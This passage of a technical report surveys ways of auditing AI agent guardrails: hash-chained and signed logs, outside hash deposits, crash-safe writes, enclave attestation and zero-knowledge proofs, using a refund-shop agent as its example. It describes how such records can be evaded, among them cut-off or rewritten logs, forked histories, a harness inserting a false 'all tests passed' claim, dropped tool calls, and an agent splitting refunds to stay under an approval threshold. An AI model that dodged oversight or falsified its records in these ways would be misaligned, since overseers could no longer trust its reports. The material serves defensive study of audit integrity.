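| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Working-group draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Agent identity, authorization and audit records |
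| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | Published December 2025 | Security risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them |

Zhao could not read the two logging standards, so it is unclear whether they will require the fields needed when a verdict is disputed. AIMS is more specific, but it is still a draft and creates no legal duty. It requires tamper-evident audit records and sets seven minimum fields. Under AIMS, a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorization.

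The minimum fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient or the amount of a refund. A shop that logged only the minimum would know that the agent requested a refund but not that it was for 140 euros. Clauses 2 and 3 would be undecidable, so the SPDR would be at most 1/3, even if every record were genuine and complete by the draft's standard. OWASP, a software security organization, asks for these arguments in the ASI02 entry of its list.

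AIMS also lets each company choose its policy and compliance criteria. That is reasonable for a general standard, since a bank and a shoe shop need different rules, but a company can follow the draft and still lack a policy precise enough to audit. Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the minimum fields and tying each approval to the exact arguments it covers. For the refund shop, the approval record would have to include the 120-euro amount.

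## Protecting verdict records from alteration and loss

Suppose that after the denial of the 140-euro refund, the agent refunds 90 euros and then 50 on the same order, as version 3 allows. An employee who doesn't want to explain this could edit one of the three verdict records or delete the last one. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, but it can't prevent it. A power failure could also destroy a record before it is saved to disk, which requires a different remedy.

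### A chain of three verdicts

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing "90 euros" to "40 euros" in the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Storing a hash next to its record achieves little, because whoever edits the record can also compute a new hash. A hash chain makes this harder by feeding each record's hash into the next one:

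h₁ = H(0, record 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, record 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, record 3)

H is the hash function and 0 stands for a fixed starting value. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the log looks like this:

| Record | Verdict | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny 140 euros | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Allow 90 euros | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Allow 50 euros | b204 | 91fa |

The employee changes record 2 to "allow 40 euros". An auditor recomputes its hash and gets 3d58 instead of b204, so the check on record 2 fails. If the employee also replaces b204 with 3d58 in record 2, that check passes, but the link between records 2 and 3 fails because record 3 still lists b204 as the previous hash. If the employee then enters 3d58 in record 3 and computes a new hash for that record, say e6c7, every check passes.

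Dropping record 3 takes no repair work at all. Records 1 and 2 still fit together, and no check fails.

The shop can guard against this by depositing the latest hash, 91fa, with someone else, such as an outside auditor. The rewritten chain ends in e6c7 and the shortened one in b204, so neither matches the deposit.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test with the same result. Its signed log detected changed entries and forged signatures, but it did not detect when entries were deleted from the end, "because nothing records how long the chain should be".

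Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a guardrail that records every login result and tool verdict in one hash chain. Its checking function recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break as a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash, or a row that doesn't match its own hash. The log is on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so a hijacked agent can't edit it, but the operator can. aiAuthZ supplies the latest hash on request, but the operator has to deposit it elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that without this deposit, a privileged user could rewrite the whole table unnoticed.

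*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) is a prototype that filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen. Its logger uses a hash chain that reveals edits and reordering. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that the checking function accepts a log with its end cut off, and even an empty one, so they do not claim that the log is complete or would survive a crash. Because the logger keeps the chain in memory, a restart could leave an empty log that passes every check.

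### What a secret key adds

The employee could repair the chain because anyone can compute SHA-256. A keyed hash, or HMAC, also needs a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't produce valid hashes for altered records. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on ten-record logs, 100 times each, and its keyed chain detected all 500 attempts. The tests did not include removing the last record, which an intruder can do without the key.

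Keyed hashes are weak evidence against the shop itself, because the shop has the key and can recompute the hashes for any entries it changes. An auditor given the key to check the log could also forge entries. Kodathala concedes a similar problem in aiAuthZ, where keyed hashes authenticate users' messages but the gateway also holds each user's key.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. If the supervisor signs the approval for 120 euros with a private key that the shop doesn't have, nobody at the shop can turn it into an approval for 140.

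An operator that signs its own log can also sign an altered version. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash-chained ones on their integrity scale, but that ranking can mislead in a dispute with the operator. If the auditor already holds the latest hash of an unsigned chain, that chain is better evidence than a signed log that only the operator has held. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing an old log proves nothing about changes made before the signature.

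The operator's signature becomes useful once someone else has a copy, because the operator can no longer disown it. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for industrial controllers, relies on this. Its controller regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of records so far and the hash of the previous checkpoint. Two different signed checkpoints for the same position are evidence that the controller gave out conflicting histories.

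### Proving that one record is in the log

To connect one refund to the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later link. If the hashes cover full records, the auditor also has to read other customers' refunds.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The shop hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. For four records A, B, C and D:

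root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

To prove that B is in the log without showing the auditor A, C or D, the shop gives the auditor B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor hashes B, combines the result with the hash of A, combines that with the combined hash of C and D, and compares the outcome with the deposited root.

The proof needs one hash per level, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. A log of about a million records (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) has 20 levels, so the proof takes

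20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

This proves that B is in the log. It does not prove that the log contains no other verdict on the same order.

### Depositing the hash outside the shop

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside deposit. Their recorder groups events into epochs, for example of 100 events each, and computes a Merkle root M for each epoch. It then links the epochs:

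R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

The symbol ∥ means the two values are joined before hashing. The recorder publishes R_t and a pointer to the previous epoch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that the operator can't rewrite. The records themselves stay with the operator.

To test the layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each version detected.

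| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle roots | With blockchain deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap events | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain missed only changes to the final event. The middle column probably makes the Merkle roots look more effective than they are, because the test compares the altered log with roots computed before the attack. An intruder who controls the machine could recompute any roots stored there. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that, after a break-in, detecting that the end of the log was cut off requires copies kept elsewhere.

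In the last row, the shop could show the customer and the auditor different logs, each internally consistent. *NovaFabric* (2026) counters this with independent witnesses who must all sign a checkpoint before anyone accepts it. Depositing the log's hash publicly also works, because the customer and the auditor can both check their logs against it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that making a deposit after every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They measured the computation each deposit needs but assumed the prices.

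The time between deposits also matters, because an intruder can rewrite anything recorded since the last one. The estimates assume one event per second, so 100 events take less than two minutes. A shop with 1,000 refund verdicts a day would take over two hours to collect 100, so it should deposit at fixed time intervals rather than wait for 100 verdicts. Hourly deposits would cost about 20 dollars a year at the estimated price on the cheaper network.

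The refund shop could email the latest hash to its auditor every hour, or have a timestamping service sign it. It probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral third party, but they did not test the alternatives. Keeping the hash in another of the shop's own systems would not be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. The shop also has to back up the records, because a hash can't restore them.

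### When a crash erases the record

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and moves it to the disk later. If the guardrail allows a refund of 120 euros and the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the refund may be paid with no record of the verdict. The remaining log is shorter but still a valid chain.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, starts from the fact that a guardrail can't return its verdict before storing anything and also guarantee that the record will survive an immediate crash. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, makes the choice explicit. It handles a new request in six steps:

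1. It evaluates the policy and reaches a verdict.
2. It assigns the next number in the sequence. Only one request at a time can pass through this step and the next two.
3. It appends the record to a file, with a checksum that reveals accidental damage.
4. Depending on the setting, it waits for the computer to confirm that the record is in permanent storage.
5. It signs a receipt with the request's identifier, the record's hash and number, and a field that states whether the record is durable.
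6. It returns the verdict with the receipt.

In the buffered setting, it skips the wait in step 4 and marks the receipt "durable=false". In the other two settings, it waits. Data sync forces the record's contents to storage, and full sync also forces the file's metadata, such as its timestamps.

With either sync setting, if the power fails before step 4 finishes, the agent never gets a verdict, so no refund goes out. After a restart, the prototype discards an unfinished last record, but it refuses to open a log if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. If the record was complete but the reply got lost, the agent can repeat the identical request and receive the original verdict without creating a second record. Once the agent has a durable receipt, the record should survive, provided the disk really stores what it confirms. With a buffered receipt, the record may be lost even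 after the agent has sent the money.

Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro, with four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Setting | Median time | 99% of requests within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

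Waiting for storage makes each request about 113 times slower than buffering. Most of the 16 milliseconds is spent queueing, because the four workers have to write in turn. The median is about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while total throughput stays near 243 requests per second. That is about 21 million verdicts a day, far more than a refund shop needs, so the shop should wait for storage before it sends any money.

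Other designs do not require waiting for each record to reach disk. *Governed MCP* (2026) estimates that a persistent write would add about 1 millisecond per decision and omits it for now. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for coding agents, blocks an operation if it can't first append an authorization record, but forcing each record to disk is optional, and its measurements were taken with that option off. A busy gateway could instead store a batch of records with one write, as *AMORT-V1* does at each checkpoint. To be as safe against crashes as a gateway that waits for each record, it would have to hold back every verdict in the batch until that write finished.

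RuntimeGuard-AI V2 also groups stored records into signed Merkle trees. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one proof took about 4 microseconds. The signature covers the number of records as well as the root, because the prototype duplicates the last hash when a level has an odd number of hashes, which gives the records A, B, C the same root as A, B, C, C. An auditor must get the public key from an independent source, since a forger could store a new key next to a new signature.

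The prototype can't detect the loss of today's verdicts when an operator restores last night's backup. A customer who kept a signed receipt could expose the loss by asking for the matching record. The measurements cover one simple text-matching policy on one computer. Beshane rebuilt the system because the code released for an earlier version had not reproduced that version's published performance. The new claims are much narrower.

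### The delay in a complete guardrail

The 8.3-millisecond median that Nian and colleagues report covers the whole guardrail, not just its log. They measured it on 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis, their group's guardrail. The time includes extracting the text from the call, a network round trip to the guardrail, scanning for risks and evaluating the policy. It was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. The same process produces signed, hash-chained records.

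Nian and colleagues don't list a forced write to disk among these steps. If the figure leaves it out, Beshane's single-worker result suggests that it would add a few milliseconds. The total would still be small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that Nian and colleagues give for a typical model response.

Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision for aiAuthZ, including two encrypted database writes. That is over 100 times faster than Beshane's forced writes, so the figure almost certainly excludes waiting for the disk. Logging overheads are comparable only if the records are equally protected against loss.

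### Which threats each measure covers

| Measure | Intruder without the key | Later edit by the operator | Rewrite of the whole log | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Reveals edits unless the intruder recomputes the later hashes | Same | No | No |
| Keyed hash or signature | Reveals edits, but not removal of the last records | No, the operator has the key | Only if the rewriter lacks the key | No |
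| Latest hash deposited elsewhere | Yes, up to the last deposit | Yes, up to the last deposit | Yes, up to the last deposit | Can reveal a loss but not repair it |
| Waiting for storage before acting | No | No | No | Yes, if the disk works |

The shop needs a hash chain, regular deposits and a forced write before each refund. Signatures are worth adding for approvals and for receipts that customers keep. Even together, these measures can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, as Zhao points out, or show that the guardrail ran the intended code.

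### Deleting personal data from a chained log

The customer with the broken kettle might ask the shop to delete the message describing the fault. If the chain's hashes cover the message itself, deleting it breaks the chain and looks like tampering. This is another reason to store the message separately and keep only its digest in the verdict record.

aiAuthZ works this way. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row with the digest and the verdict, so the chain still verifies. It also adds an entry for the deletion, which lets an auditor distinguish it from a secret one. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the encryption key. The difference matters for backups, because an old copy of the message stays readable as long as the key exists. aiAuthZ encrypts all sensitive data under one master key, so destroying that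 key would erase every customer's data at once.

Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key. It derives that key from an epoch key, and the epoch key from a master secret. An auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to those events without being able to read any others. But deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event, because the operator can derive the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the operator must destroy or re-encrypt the epoch key. By the same reasoning, this isn't enough either, because anyone with the master secret can derive the epoch key again.

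More simply, the shop can encrypt each customer's message with its own random key and keep those keys out of the ordinary backups. Deleting the key then makes every copy of the message unreadable without breaking the chain. If the shop mixed a secret random value into the digest to prevent guessing, it should delete that value too. The order number, the amounts and the verdict remain. It is unsettled whether this satisfies the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone could still link the remaining data to the customer.

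## Proving that the guardrail ran

Suppose the refund shop sells through an online marketplace that requires every refund to pass version 3 of the policy. The marketplace can't inspect the shop's servers. The shop can send a signed verdict record, but the signature shows only that the shop vouches for it. The shop may have run version 2, or no guardrail at all, and filled in the record afterwards.

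If the shop also shares its rules and facts, the marketplace can replay the verdict and confirm that version 3 requires it. Replay can't show that the guardrail computed the verdict at the time. It also doesn't work for a model judge, or for rules that the shop keeps secret. To provide better evidence, the shop can run the guardrail on hardware that signs a statement about the program it loaded, or attach a mathematical proof of the computation.

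### From enclave to attestation

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use trusted hardware to expose a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or runs a modified version. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, called an enclave. The system works in five steps:

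1. The developer packs the open-source guardrail, its settings and the code that connects it to the agent into one program.
2. When the program loads into the enclave, the TEE computes a hash of it. This hash is called the measurement, m.
3. The program then loads the developer's agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its prompts can stay private.
4. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the guardrail. After each response, the program requests an attestation, which contains m and a second hash, d = H(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the response.
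5. The TEE signs the attestation with a key that the developer can't reach.

The user checks three things. The signature must trace back to the TEE platform's published certificate, which rules out a forgery. The measurement must match the one the user computes from the open-source program, which shows that this guardrail was running. Finally, d must match the hash of the user's own message and the response, so the developer can't reuse an attestation from another conversation. In simulated attacks, the checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the attestation and all 100 changes to the response.

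For a refund, x should contain the proposed action, the facts and the policy version, and r should be the verdict. Jin and colleagues built a chat version that leaves x out of the hash. If the shop did the same, an attested "allow" could be attached to a refund of any amount.

### Speed and cost on Amazon's servers

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A small server inside the enclave was the agent's only route to a language model, which let the guardrail intercept everything. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and Loki, which checks a response's claims against the web.

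| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s |
| Agent's response, safety examples | 2.05 s | 2.83 s |
| Agent's response, factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s |
| Creating the attestation | – | 0.098 s |
| User's checks | – | 0.005 s |

The enclave's encryption and network proxies made each step 25% to 38% slower. Neither this slowdown nor the extra tenth of a second matters much for a refund.

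The enclave server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server at $0.0104. The enclave has to hold its whole software environment in memory, so it needs a larger machine. For a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day, the server would still cost less than half a cent per request.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation doesn't show that the guardrail is accurate. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of the content it flagged was unsafe. An attestation also doesn't rule out that a dishonest developer has found a way around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

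An attestation doesn't show that the facts were right either, any more than LEANGUARD's proofs do.

Both Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 ran on outside services, not in the enclave. The measured code specifies which service to call and how, and can check the service's certificate, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model. For clause 4, an attestation could show that the shop sent the kettle message to the judge's provider and used the answer it got back, which an auditor can't learn from a stored prompt and output. To prove which model produced the answer, someone would have to run the model in trusted hardware or prove its computation.

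### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The prover first turns the computation into equations. Clause 2 of the refund policy requires that the refund leave a balance of at least zero:

200 − 50 − 140 = 10

To show that 10 is not negative, the prover writes it in binary:

10 = 1×8 + 0×4 + 1×2 + 0×1

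Each digit b must satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. A refund of 160 euros would leave −10, which no set of such digits can represent. The prover commits to its values and then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the values broke an equation. The marketplace could check the proof without learning the amounts.

The equations can include the rules as well as the amounts, so an operator can also hide its policy.

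### A verdict under secret rules

Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026), in *ERC-8354*, propose a standard for such verdicts on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called contracts. They compare the problem to a company expense card. The card network checks every purchase against fraud rules that it keeps from cardholders and merchants, because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide." Under their proposal:

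1. The operator registers a hash of its secret rule set in a public registry, under a version number.
2. The agent proposes an action, and the operator's own software evaluates it against the rules.
3. The software produces a proof that rules with the registered hash give this verdict on this action.
4. A contract executes the action only if the proof is valid, the action matches the one in the proof, and the verdict has neither expired nor served for an earlier action.

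The contract can also read which of four results the software reached: the policy allowed the action, a rule refused it, no rule authorized it, or the software could not evaluate the policy. An auditor can therefore distinguish a refusal from a technical failure without seeing the rules. A denial never goes on the blockchain, but the operator can show an auditor the proof of that denial.

The proof covers an interpreter, a fixed program that reads the rules as data. If the operator compiled its rules into the program instead, every rule change would require a new key for checking proofs.

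In the *ERC-8354* discussion, a reviewer asked why an operator who alone knows the rules shouldn't just sign the verdict. The reply was that a signature requires trusting the operator, while a proof lets the other party check that the operator applied the committed rules. This prevents the operator from inventing a rule afterwards to justify a refusal. But the proofs will also be valid if the operator commits to a rule that allows everything, or if a faulty interpreter evaluates the rules incorrectly.

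The proof also doesn't show where the facts came from. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) compares similar systems on whether they tie the proved value to the system of record, and lists the earliest as not addressing this. In the refund case, the supervisor could sign the approval for 120 euros, and the proof could include a check of that signature.

### How far the proposal has got

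ERC-8354 is a draft created on 16 July 2026. According to Fatonie and colleagues' update log, they marked it ready for review on 31 July, and it still needed one more editor's review before Ethereum's editors could merge it. It can't become final until two other standards it depends on are final.

A contract has checked a real proof, but nobody has audited the code. As of 5 August, the code could prove only that an action was on a list of permitted actions, which is not enough for clause 2 because that clause compares amounts. The authors said that this code compiles the policy into the program and that they had not yet demonstrated the interpreter. However, the draft text Ethereum published calls the working program an interpreter.

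The refund shop pays by card, so an Ethereum contract couldn't stop its refunds. The payment provider would have to check the proof before sending the money.

### What it costs to prove rules and models

Proving that a guardrail applied a simple rule takes little computation. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, has an optional proof that covers a narrow authorization check with 13,284 equations, but not the system's full policy language.

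Proving the decision of a complete rule engine takes more computation. In *Prezta*, Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) prove decisions under access policies written in XACML, a standard policy language, so that industrial devices too weak to evaluate a policy can check the result. They rely on the proof being sound and don't need it to hide any data. Their optimizations cut the proving time from about 20 minutes to under 30 seconds, most of which goes into checking the signature on the user's identity token. They estimate that a faster method for that check would bring the median to 7 seconds. For the refund shop, proving that the supervisor signed the approval could likewise take more computation than proving that 120 is less than 140.

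Language models are much harder to prove. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collect published figures for models of several sizes, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives one for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The hardware differs, so only the rough scale is comparable:

| What the proof covers | Time to create it | Time to check it |
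|---|---|---|
| Narrow authorization check (CATP) | 0.05 s, or 0.5 s with setup | Under 0.001 s |
| Access policy and signed identity token (Prezta) | About 28 s | Tens of milliseconds |
| One pass through GPT-2, a small language model | 21.8 s | Not given |
| One pass through Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 2.36 s |
| One pass through a 13-billion-parameter model | 803 s | Not given |

Guardrail classifiers can be smaller, such as Na's LeanGuard, which has roughly 400 million parameters. Xia and colleagues' survey reports a proving speed of 86 tokens a minute for the model closest in size, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. If that rate also applies to text the model only reads, proving a run on a 500-token prompt with the policy and the kettle story would take about six minutes.

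Older estimates of the proving time for long answers are much higher. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an extrapolation that proving 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, but this assumes a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove a whole text at once. One vendor claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would bring the 500-token case below ten seconds. Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

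*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern deployed AI systems, rates zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs as "Requires R&D" and finds that none of the four vendors it examined sells them.

The shop could also pay before the proof is ready. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that creates proofs in the background without delaying the model's answers. This would work for an auditor, but not for a marketplace that wants proof before the money goes out.

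A proof would show whether this model produced this output from this prompt, which rerunning a model judge can't do. But the provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to integer or fixed-point numbers, and the converted model may reach different verdicts in close cases, so the shop would have to use it for its actual decisions too. The proof also wouldn't show whether the kettle story is plausible. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a model can compute a wrong answer correctly and pass the check.

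### Attestation or proof?

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient must trust | The hardware or cloud provider, and the measured program | The cryptography, and the program that the proof covers |
| Cost | 25–38% more time, about 0.1 s per attestation and a larger server | From under a second for a simple rule to many minutes for a model |
| Model judge | Practical, but an outside model provider needs separate trust | Slow even for small models, apart from the vendor's claim |
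| Secret rules | Not in Jin and colleagues' design, which needs a public guardrail | Yes |

Attestation is currently the better choice for the refund shop, especially if a model judges clause 4. The marketplace would have to trust Amazon, but the shop may already depend on Amazon to run its servers. A proof makes more sense when the parties share no trusted provider and the rules are simple.

Trusted hardware could probably support secret rules too. The enclave could run a public interpreter, load the rules as private data, and include their hash in the attestation. This would give the shop much of what ERC-8354 offers without the proving time, but Jin and colleagues did not test this design.

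Both methods can prove that an action was authorized, but not what happened next. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates evidence of authorization from evidence of execution. A valid proof for a 120-euro refund doesn't show that the shop paid 120 euros. Neither method covers a refund that never reached the guardrail.

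### What secret rules cost an auditor

A good reason to keep fraud rules secret is that customers who know the threshold in clause 3 can split their refunds to stay below it. Secrecy may not last, though, because an agent that can get a refund of 100 euros but not 101 has found the threshold.

If the rules are secret, someone who is refused can't see the reason or argue with it. An auditor who can't see the rules can confirm that the shop applied a registered rule set, but can't compare the code with the written policy, and so would miss a dropped clause, an invented 30-day limit or the gap that allows split refunds.

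ERC-8354 partly solves this by registering a plain hash of the rules. The shop can show the rules privately to an auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the hash registered for that version. The registry must keep the hashes of old versions, and the shop must keep the rules themselves. Rules simple enough to guess need a random value added before hashing, just as refund amounts do.

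All this depends on the shop's cooperation or on someone with the power to compel it. The draft on Ethereum's site calls an operator that will show its rules to nobody "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps". It encourages operators to publish who can demand the rules, on what grounds and how quickly.

Another draft, *ERC-8366*, hides only the policy's parameters and has the agent create the proof. For the refund policy, this could mean publishing clause 3 without the 100-euro figure. An auditor could then see that the clause applies to each refund separately and spot the splitting problem without knowing the threshold.

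The refund shop could publish clauses 1 and 2, since knowing them doesn't help anyone get around them. It could hide the threshold in clause 3 if splitting becomes a problem, and give its auditor the full policy.

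## Whether the records are complete and true

Suppose an auditor checks the refund shop's log for September. Every hash in the chain is correct, and the last one matches the hash the shop deposited with the auditor, so nobody has changed the entries since the deposit. But some entries may have been false when the harness wrote them, and the harness may never have written entries for some refunds. The harness that runs the agent usually writes the log too, so the auditor has no independent record to check it against.

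In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present can check such a record. They tried the harness's own hash chain, then careful readers, then comparison with a log kept outside the harness.

### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen frameworks, mostly for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the records. Three kept an append-only audit log, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

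A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every finding. A model from another company also found no qualifying record in any of the sixteen frameworks. People checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit covers only what the frameworks ship with, so a company that routes its agent's model calls through a separate gateway may already have an independent record.

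They then gave aider, one of the coding agents, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a claim that all the tests had passed, which the model had never made. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification. The chain worked as designed, because it protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true.

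### The tool calls that SWE-agent lost

Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its refusal. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept.

Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5 and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 (9%) were missing, and nothing in the records revealed a gap.

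SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, so they changed no files, but they would still matter to someone auditing a guardrail. If the refund shop's harness worked this way, the model could request refunds of 140, 90 and 50 euros in one reply without leaving a record. An auditor looking for attempts to avoid the approval threshold would miss this one.

Most harnesses did better. Among 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The model also mattered: with Claude Sonnet 5, only 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records were misleading. A team that has tested its harness for missing entries should therefore repeat the test when it changes models.

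### What careful readers notice

In the main test of readers, five harnesses each ran fourteen software-repair tasks twice with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 runs in total. Three language models then had to name the fault the agent had worked on after reading the records, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes.

The readers also had to decide whether anyone had altered a record. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one change in each copy, either deleting an entry, rewriting one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or inventing one. They refined their method until a model that saw both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

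| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| People | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, because the models could name the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But a reader who understands a record can't necessarily tell whether it is genuine. Claude was the most useful model for spotting alterations, though it noticed only half of them. Gemini noticed more, but it wasn't much help because it also flagged two in five genuine records as altered.

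Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is nothing to read. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The models also overstated how well their evidence was supported. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label each one by whether anything besides the agent's own words supported it. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as supported, but a mechanical check found support for only 69%. The gap was much larger for Gemini (96% against 41%) and DeepSeek (94% against 48%). The check was lenient, since it counted tool output that the harness had filed itself. In the refund case, a model that does this might treat the agent's remark that "the supervisor approved 140 euros"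 as the approval itself.

### Comparing the record with a second writer's ledger

A second logger doesn't have to rely on the harness's own records. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues built a logger around those two actions. A proxy logs each request to the model and each reply. A monitor logs each process that starts, its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness.

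Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record:

1. It splits the record into units, such as a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output.
2. It looks for every ledger unit in the record. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
3. It looks for every record unit in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness invented or rewrote it.
4. It ignores a short list of differences that arise in normal operation, such as error messages that the harness writes itself.

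The shop could do the same for refunds by using the payment provider's list as the ledger. With some invented entries, the comparison might look like this:

| Harness's log | Payment provider's list | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 90 euros | 90 euros | Match |
| 50 euros | 50 euros | Match |
| – | 150 euros | Missing from the log |
| 30 euros | – | Invented, or never paid |

The payment provider can't confirm that the 140-euro refund was denied, because no money moved. For denials, the shop needs a record of the calls to the model. The auditor would find the agent's request for 140 euros there and could ask for the matching verdict.

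### How many alterations the comparison found

The comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records. Dai and colleagues then tested it on records in which they had changed one entry:

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
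| GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek records were new to the comparison, but its false-alarm rate on them depends on which differences it ignores. It flagged 37 clean records when it ignored only the differences named in advance. It flagged one after the researchers added more differences to ignore, based partly on what they had seen in these records.

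The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption beforehand. The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had lost those tool calls. The rules were also strict enough to catch mismatches, since the software flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with the ledgers of different runs. The result for the two additional harnesses is a little weaker because it relies on a correction to how one harness's omissions were counted.

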